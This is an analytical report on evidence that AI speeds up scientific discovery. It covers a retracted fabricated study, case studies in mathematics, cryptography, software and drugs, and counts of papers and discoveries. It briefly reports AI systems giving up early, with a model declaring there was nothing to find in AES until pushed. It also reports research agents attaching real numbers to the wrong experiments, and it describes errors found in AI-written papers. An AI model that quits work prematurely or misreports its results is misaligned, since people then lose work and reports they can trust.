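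### The discredited study of a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper whose data MIT later said could not be trusted. For about six months, economists thought it gave them much better evidence than they'd had before. The paper claimed to show what happened when a company with more than 1,000 researchers gave some of them an AI tool for finding new materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, it reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

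The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper. Two leading MIT economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised it, and Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. But months before MIT acted, a writer at the Good Science Project read the whole paper, including the appendices, and doubted that an early-stage doctoral student had time to manually classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes from unfamiliar fields.

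Acemoglu and Autor later developed their own concerns and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, because Toner-Rodgers had not requested this himself, and said that he was no longer at MIT. He seems to have invented the entire study, according to the WSJ's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*.

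The paper had seemed to follow AI's effect through several steps of the loop in a real industrial laboratory, from new materials to patents to products. None of the genuine trials does this, as they measure only ideas, revisions, finished tasks or a start-up's first revenue. The invented numbers were also plausible, because the effect shrank from 44% for new materials to 17% for products, much as a theory of bottlenecks would predict. Acemoglu and Autor asked people to stop relying on the findings because the findings were already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Any forecast or review from late 2024 or early 2025 that cites the 44% needs rechecking.

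### Why a faster step need not mean a faster loop

The formula for slow tasks applies to every trial that measures a single step. For example, if writing code takes up 30% of a research project's time and AI cuts coding time by 18%, the larger of METR's two recent estimates, the whole project takes only about 5% less time.

Generating ideas faster can also create a backlog in evaluating them. In the product study, each idea received about 20 ratings and each rater judged about 40 ideas, so a pool of 1,000 ideas would need about 500 raters. A model can write the 1,000 ideas for almost nothing, but the company then has to pay for ten times as many evaluations as for 100, or evaluate each idea less carefully. The Procter & Gamble experiment avoided this problem because it limited everybody to five ideas, but people with AI still chose less well.

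Trials also compare a few people who have a tool with others who don't, so their results may not hold once everyone has it. A company that asks GPT-4 for product ideas gains an advantage, but if fifty companies ask, they will get many of the same ideas. The number of distinct products would then rise much less than each company's own result suggests. Wang and colleagues worry that scientists who all take advice from similar models may likewise end up writing more similar papers.

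The loop speeds up only if the results of one round improve the next. A better proposal at Procter & Gamble helps only if the company develops it, customers buy it, and the money or the knowledge goes into further research. The experiment ended after one day, so it could not show whether any of this happened.

Trials can also underestimate AI. They need a control group, so they test AI as a tool on work that a person could also do alone, and leave out work that nobody would have attempted without it. AI that works by itself is also hard to measure. Some of METR's programmers set an agent to work, did something else while it ran, and then could not say how long the task had taken them. The start-up experiment suggests that the largest gains may come from reorganizing a whole business, and a trial of one step cannot detect those gains.

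### Why trials age quickly

The product study used ideas that GPT-4 wrote in May 2023, and the journal accepted it in July 2026. Results on the same assignment changed with later models. GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from April 2024, scored 0.76 for diversity, almost level with the students. But o3-mini, from January 2025, kept proposing desk organisers and scored only 0.50. So a result for one model may not hold even for others released within a year of it.

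For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. The interviewees described companies updating a model in the middle of a study, participants becoming better at using AI, and control groups that could easily open a chatbot. One pointed out that people often confuse how well participants perform with today's AI and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial lasting a few weeks can measure only their current performance.

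Findings about people may stay true longer than findings about models. The programmers misjudged their own speed, and better models will not necessarily correct that. People may also keep finding it hard to choose among AI-written ideas, unless AI becomes good at choosing too.

As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it. Wang and colleagues could run their trial because many scientists in early 2024 did not yet use AI routinely. Eighteen months later, METR was losing the programmers and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. Trials that compare work with and without AI therefore become least accurate when AI's effect is largest.

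METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from holding any back but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

Paskov and colleagues also discuss phased rollouts, in which an organisation gives a new tool to a random group first and to everyone else later. This design would suit industrial laboratories, because nobody has to give up an AI system they already use. A company could then compare the two groups' materials, patents and products, as Toner-Rodgers claimed to have done. But the comparison ends when the second group gets the tool, and few companies would delay that for the years it can take for a new material to become a product.

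## Discoveries and tools that AI has produced

Randomised trials cannot measure a result such as a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for nearly 80 years, so the evidence comes from single cases. For each case, it helps to ask who chose the problem, what the AI did, how people checked the result, what it cost, and whether anybody has turned it into a technology. The cases below range from mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking, to drug development, where checking takes years.

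### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, by rescaling a grid so that a longer distance became the unit. The C/log log n term shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

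On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. It gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, including this one, to see whether the model could contribute to research.

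Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from an endless sequence of richer systems, each larger than the last. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, the model generated the proof in one go, and people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

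The tools were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, says that to find the same argument, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to extend the old construction to other number systems, and know the relevant number theory well. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This is an example of the burden of knowledge, made worse by a shared belief about the answer. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, similarly says that believing the conjecture probably held people back.

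Timothy Gowers was alarmed when he misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guesses that the counterexample needs only a few short hints. He doesn't expect his relief to last, and bets that AI will soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they had looked.

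Human mathematicians improved the result quickly. The model's argument needed many prime numbers to behave in a particular way, and Will Sawin read it and saw that one was enough. The simplified proof in the companion paper gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, barely above Erdős's. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin then reached 1.014114. Ignoring a constant factor, that multiplies the number of pairs by about 1.2 for a million points and by 26 for 10^100 points. The best upper limit is still n^(4/3), from 1984. Senger had been stuck for years trying to lower it and published the unfinished attempt because the AI result had revived interest. The proof has already led to new questions and new work, but not to any technology.

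OpenAI had good reason to get the proof checked before announcing it. In October 2025, according to the website Live in the Future (2026), one of its vice-presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days, Bloom showed that the model had only found solutions already in print.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must determine whether any assignment of true or false to a group of variables satisfies every rule in a list, where each rule involves up to three variables. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments. The best algorithms were faster than trying them all, but their running time was still 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesised that no algorithm could avoid this. Other researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

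On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs, a few hours apart, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report, says that both companies' models had reached their proofs on the same day, 16 October. The coincidence suggests that the strongest models in general had become capable of finding the result, and that it did not depend on one lucky run. Three outside experts spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable before the company published it. Both companies had a computer check their proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still refutes the hypothesis.

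When the number of rules grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the new running time is 2^(constant × n/√log n). The exponent per variable now falls as n grows, but very slowly. Raising n from 2^16, about 65,000, to 2^64, about 18 billion billion, only halves it.

Nobody will run the algorithms, because they beat older methods only on impossibly large problems. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large. For formulas with as many rules as variables, Anthropic's algorithm as published is faster only above 2^33,858 rules. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to 2^420, but the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Better engineering won't close the gap, because Majdoddin shows, using the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can be faster on general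 formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

The refutation matters much more as knowledge. By Anthropic's estimate, over 800 published papers assumed the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, and proves that the older hypothesis amounts to ruling out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n/√log n is bigger than n^0.99 for very large n. Researchers can still use the usual kind of argument to show that other problems are hard, but the conclusions are somewhat weaker. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the result to any problem whose guessed answers a computer can check. If checking takes t steps, a computer can find an answer without guessing in time that grows more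 slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of t.

All three papers appeared within about five weeks. Majdoddin, who has no co-author, chose the questions, and Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs and drafted the text. AI therefore shortened the follow-up work as well as the discovery.

In an AFP interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He said AI will now do much or most of the solving and leave people the less glamorous work, "until next year, when AI progresses further". He would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they thought of the solution, because he considers that explanation often worth more than the solution.

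### Proofs that a computer can check

Both companies used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which a small, trusted program checks every step. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means and that the proof's assumptions are true.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been checked in Lean, a proof checker. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that anyone checking the translation into Lean has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. In September, a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. The question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize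 Problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians were confident in the answer because of the Lean check.

AI now also writes proofs in Lean, which used to be slow work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that turned the unit distance disproof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The developers let it assume two earlier theorems and compared both with the original papers by hand. A second system, Aleph Prover, independently wrote the disproof in about 33,000 lines, assuming the same two theorems. In mathematics, AI is speeding up both finding and checking proofs, which are separate tasks in the bottleneck models.

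But a Lean check doesn't help anybody understand a proof. Bloom asks whether each AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. His answer for unit distance is a "moderated yes". The result showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it produced no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

### A signature scheme withdrawn

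Digital signatures let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. Large quantum computers could break most of the schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements. One entry was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

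On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring the original level of security would require keys twice as long, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

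Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mainly advised the AI agents on how to organise their work. The researchers could easily check whether the attack worked by running it.

This case changed a technology faster than any other here, though it did so by removing a candidate that nobody had yet deployed. NIST publishes candidates so that people can find such flaws early. An AI reviewer that works for 60 hours could make that public review much shorter, and designers could use one before they submit.

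The same announcement described a second attack, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) finds the two results very different in quality. The AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs far too much computation for anyone to carry out, so nobody could test it by running it. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers who were not cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

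In the AES work, people also had to push the model to keep looking. Early runs ended with the model reporting that there was nothing to find, because so many experts had already studied AES. A researcher kept telling it to stay on the target and look for something worth publishing. On the unit distance problem, by contrast, the model pursued an idea that people had thought hopeless.

### Software that people already use

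Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and was tired of fixing the resulting crashes and leaks. The language Rust prevents many such errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies working at once. At Anthropic's list prices, this would have cost about $165,000.

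Sumner chose the project and spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each Zig pattern. Some copies of Claude then wrote the code, and others looked for faults in it without seeing the writers' reasoning. The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so worked on the new version unchanged. One full run makes more than a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms.

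Sumner counts 19 faults that still got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so outside confirmation is useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found evidence that it already contained the new version.

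Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year, and they would have had to stop all other work. He would never have allowed that, so the rewrite would not have happened without AI. The 11 days don't include the time it took to bring the new version into use. Claude Code adopted it on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge, and in early July Bun's own users could get it only as a test release.

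In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. Google said the rule had been running for over a year and had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Engineers had set the goal, and they could easily score each candidate on a simulation of past workloads. The rule is a few lines of ordinary code, so they could also read it before relying on it.

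### One drug, from design to trial

For most drugs, simulations based on past data can't replace testing in patients. Rentosertib, one of the best-documented drugs that AI helped design, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The drug company Insilico Medicine chose the disease, then used AI to pick a protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it.

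| Stage | Approximate dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
| Animal safety tests, then a first tiny dose in people | February to November 2021 | 9 months |
| Safety trials in healthy volunteers | 2022 to early 2023 | 1 year |
| First trial in patients | mid-2023 to autumn 2024 | 15 to 18 months |

AI clearly shortened only the first stage, design. If that stage would otherwise have taken four years, AI saved two and a half, and the first patient results came after a little over five years instead of nearly eight. Larger trials and approval could easily take another five years, so AI would have cut the total time by about a fifth. Eliminating the design stage entirely would save only another 18 months.

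The trial shows why testing a drug is slow. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for just 12 weeks, but the hospitals first had to find 71 people with a rare disease who were willing to take part. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but the 95% ranges for these two figures overlap and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial has to settle whether the drug works.

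AI can also produce many more leads than anyone could follow up. In work by OpenAI that Noahpinion describes, thousands of agents each took one disrupted gene from a data set on the mouse brain, examined how cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The researchers estimated that people would have needed months to a year to do the same analysis. The agents' judgments of which findings were new and valuable agreed with those of experts who did not know the source. The passage Noahpinion quotes describes the results only as leads that help scientists decide which experiments to do next, although Noahpinion itself calls them a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease.

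### Materials and automated laboratories

An automated laboratory is designed to shorten the experiments as well. Software picks a target and a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the product. If the attempt fails, the software changes the recipe and tries again without waiting for a person.

In 2023, the developers of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. They had chosen most of the targets with the help of computer predictions of stable crystals. The following year, chemists who re-examined the data concluded that the lab had found no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed an ordered arrangement.

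In each of those cases the robots had made something, and the weak step was identifying it. The software compared X-ray measurements with the expected pattern, but ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar patterns. An expert can often tell them apart, but only by spending time on each sample, which the laboratory was meant to avoid. GNoME's 2.2 million predicted crystal structures present the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Even at the A-Lab's reported pace of 41 compounds in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 2,500 years to make them all, not counting the time to test whether they were useful.

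### Why checking costs so much more in some fields

| Result | Time to find it | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK weakness | 60 hours, including the check | Ran the attack |
| AES attack | 1 week | Two researchers, for nearly a month |
| Bun rewrite | 11 days, including the tests | Over a million automatic checks per run |
| Rentosertib | 18 months | More than 3½ years of safety tests and trials, with more to come |
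| A-Lab compounds | 17 days | Automatic X-ray analysis, which other chemists later disputed |

Checking a result is usually easier in mathematics and software than in drugs and materials, but the difficulty depends on whether a computer can carry out the test. The attack on AES is pure mathematics, yet checking it took about four times as long as finding it, because the attack required too much computation to run and nobody had written the argument in Lean. A faster model could have reduced the total time from five weeks to four at best.

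Fast checks also depend on earlier human work. Bun's tests had accumulated over five years, and Lean proofs use libraries of mathematics that people had built. A company whose old software has no tests would have to write them before it could do what Sumner did in 11 days. AI can help with that, as it does with Lean. In medicine, AI could help plan a trial or find suitable patients, but a trial of a 12-week treatment would still take at least 12 weeks.

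This fits Benjamin Jones's expectation that AI will speed up mathematics and software far more than drug development. Anthropic's researchers are already short of time to check Claude's results. They spent most of the months before the HAWK announcement on this work, and they expect people to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

### The attempts nobody publishes

Companies choose which results to announce and rarely announce failures. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Each solution would have cost $4,000 if it tried 20 problems in total, or $200,000 if it tried 1,000, at which point a human mathematician might be competitive on cost. OpenAI also didn't say in the unit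 distance announcement how many of the other Erdős problems the model had failed to solve.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Paturi notes that publishing a proof doesn't give other researchers access to the model that found it. Even released models can become unavailable. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls took Fable, the model Sumner had used, out of service for a while.

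Selective reporting affects some conclusions much more than others. A proof that passes a Lean check is correct however many attempts failed before it, and Bun's users have a working program. These cases show that AI can do such things, but not how often it succeeds or what a typical success costs, and both numbers matter for estimating how much faster research will go. Drug trials are easier to judge in this respect because companies normally have to register them before they start, so there is a record even of trials whose results are never published. The A-Lab's developers also reported the 17 targets it failed to make. An AI company could make success rates in mathematics easier to judge by publishing its list of problems before the model starts work.

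## Whether discoveries are arriving faster

Single cases show that AI can make discoveries, but not whether people are making more of them each year. To measure that, researchers count results across a whole field and look for a change in the trend. Papers are the easiest results to count, and their number has risen steeply, but AI makes a paper easier to write whether or not it contains anything new. Solved problems, newly found software flaws and speed records are closer to discoveries than papers are, though only a few fields have usable counts of them.

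### Scientists who write with AI post more papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To detect AI use, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They counted a later paper as AI-assisted if the wording of its abstract looked more like the rewritten versions than the originals, and treated its authors as AI users from then on.

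The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in adopters' output with the change in similar non-adopters' output over the same months. For example, if adopters go from 2 papers a year to 3 while non-adopters go from 2 to 2.2, adopters write about 36% more than if they had followed the non-adopters' trend.

The estimated gain was 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. It was smallest, at 23.7%, for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and largest, at 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This suggests that much of the gain comes from AI making writing easier, since it helps most where English is likely to be a second language.

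The design controls for lasting differences between authors and for anything that raises everyone's output. It can't control for changes that happen to an author around the time they adopt AI. For example, someone who finishes a large project may write several papers about it and start using AI to write them, in which case the project would explain the increase in output.

Detecting AI use introduces further errors. If the software wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts, a scientist who wrote one paper without AI has a 5% chance of being counted as an AI user, while one who wrote ten has a 40% chance, so productive scientists are more likely to be counted as adopters. Other errors hide some of AI's effect by putting AI users in the comparison group. The software reads only abstracts, so it misses scientists who use AI only for code or data analysis. It also misses those who heavily edit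 the AI's text, and it can't tell which co-author used AI. When Kusumegi and colleagues tried other detection methods and thresholds, the gain changed in size but stayed positive. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gain.

They also found that, among papers with no trace of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while the opposite was true among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. One possible reason is that the most elaborate text comes from authors who left most of the writing to AI. If so, the result would mean that heavy reliance on AI is more common in weak papers, not that AI makes a paper weaker.

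### arXiv's limit on submitters

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives these figures on arXiv's behalf. Growth sped up within the last two years, from 30% in the first to 51% in the second, based on the September 2025 figure of 26,646 in RMF24's Polish news report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

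According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), arXiv received 270,685 papers from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. September's total alone slightly exaggerates the year's increase. At September's rate, each of the 150 to 300 volunteers who screen papers would have to look at four to nine a day, including weekends.

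On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Moderators had reported thin, narrow papers, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. In Gault (2026), a 404 Media report, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small group of authors whose many low-quality papers delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv had already stopped taking review articles in computer science, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

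Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large teams can take turns. The limit would also do little if most of the growth came from more people submitting one or two papers each. A single month of data can't show which explanation is right.

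### More papers, but not more in each one

In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand used arXiv's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers to look for signs that the papers themselves had improved. The number of papers had more than quadrupled in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, but growth had sped up only a little, and only recently, in most other categories. Much of the new work was about AI itself. More than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned large language models or something similar.

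Authors who were already on arXiv before 2020 are now named on more papers each year. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, their output was roughly flat. Suppose two researchers each write three papers a year alone, and then start adding each other as co-authors. Each is now named on six papers a year, although the total they write is still six. If adopters also joined more teams, this could explain some of the gain that Kusumegi and colleagues measured.

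Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Brand also had AI models review 4,800 proofs. If authors were using AI to check proofs before posting them, the share of proofs with errors that AI can catch should have fallen. It did not fall in 2025 and may have risen slightly, partly because of simple algebra mistakes. Brand suspects that many mathematicians had not yet adopted the tools. These yearly comparisons end in 2025, before the steepest growth in submissions.

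### Counting discoveries directly

For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, the evaluator that ran the trials with programmers, had AI agents collect every public series of discoveries they could find. METR audited the results and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, but warns that mistakes probably remain.

Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit, rose most sharply. The table compares four projects, including cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, an encryption library.

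| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The shares for Firefox and Microsoft may be low because people often don't record their use of AI, or because companies are searching harder by every method for fear of AI-assisted attackers. Some of the extra flaws are more than trivial. In cURL, the number rated above low severity rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than six months. But the number of flaws that attackers use has grown much less. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reported flaws grew 45%.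 Attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap could still close.

For mathematics, METR found some acceleration but thought it hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July 2026, but that doesn't show how many were important. Lists of famous open problems are a better test, but most are too short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in roughly the next eight months, counting one that was half-solved. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about one in eight.

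There are far more Erdős problems, but METR had to guess when each was solved from the year of the paper cited in the database, a method the database's maintainer warns against. By this measure, solutions also came faster in 2024, and METR can't explain why.

Seven series tracking optimisations (faster or more efficient algorithms) showed no clear change in pace. AI set the latest accepted record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier improvements had been as large. Stockfish, a chess program, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and by August AI had contributed one small speed-up. METR found the lack of a clear change puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried.

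### What happened after August

The mathematics in METR's series was out of date within weeks. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 26 years since they were set in 2000. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI also published solutions to 372 long-standing problems on 6 October. Each took, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

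One of METR's flat optimisation series also jumped. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to some power, and mathematicians had lowered the best proved power from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* lists a result of 2.25 in the October release, about 30 times the improvement of the previous 34 years. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so it adds to knowledge but has not yet improved any program.

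Mathematical discoveries are therefore arriving much faster than before, but it is uncertain how long the new pace will last. OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of a collection of about 4,000 open problems that people had built up over decades. Better models may solve many of the rest, but after that somebody will have to pose new questions worth answering.

OpenAI has not published a list of the problems its agents failed to solve, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a controlled test on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Each attempt had a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none. The two solutions cost at most $20,400, and a 3% success rate across 4,000 problems would give 120 solutions. A low success rate can therefore still produce many results when attempts are this cheap.

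METR suggests several reasons why some fields have sped up more than others. People may spend more on AI in those fields, AI may suit them better, or companies may keep certain discoveries secret, which seems likely for methods of building AI. METR notes that only fields whose results are easy to check have a single number to track. Its series contain no biology, chemistry or physics, where judging a result takes experiments or the opinion of other specialists. So even a sharp rise in every series would show little about the sciences in which Benjamin Jones expects AI to help least.

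### The load on people who check

Scientists outside mathematics already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google in *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a strong demand for ways to verify AI output.

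Economics offers the best evidence on how much checking AI-written papers need. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project in which AI uses public data to write whole papers on the effects of government policies. According to an Economist article in Hindustan Times, an AI verifier examined 1,000 of these papers and found errors in all of them. In 842 papers, at least one error was severe, and some of the severe errors invalidated the main result.

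The Economist asked Refine, a company that sells checks of research papers, to examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Refine used several AI models and flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. Most were minor, but one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

The two sets of papers aren't directly comparable, so we can't conclude that AI-written papers are eight times as likely to be seriously wrong. Different software checked each set, and a person looked over the serious errors in the set Refine checked. "Severe" and "grave" may not mean the same thing. More importantly, the APE papers hadn't been refereed, while referees had already rejected most of the weaker journal submissions. If 30% of the human drafts were flawed and referees rejected three quarters of those, about one in ten of the remaining papers would still be flawed.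 A fair test would run the same software on unreviewed drafts from both humans and AI, or put the AI papers through review at the same journals.

Even so, 842 in 1,000 is a heavy burden for whoever reads the papers next. AI agents make it worse because they can run 100 analyses very quickly, and at the usual 5% threshold, 100 analyses of an effect that doesn't exist will produce about five significant results. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres, cited in the same article, calculate that guarding against this would take about 7,000 checks for an agent, compared with 50 for a human author. The Journal of Political Economy plans to raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage careless papers.

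AI agents also make mistakes that are hard to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment or measure. Software that only checks whether a number appears in the agent's files will accept nearly all of these numbers.

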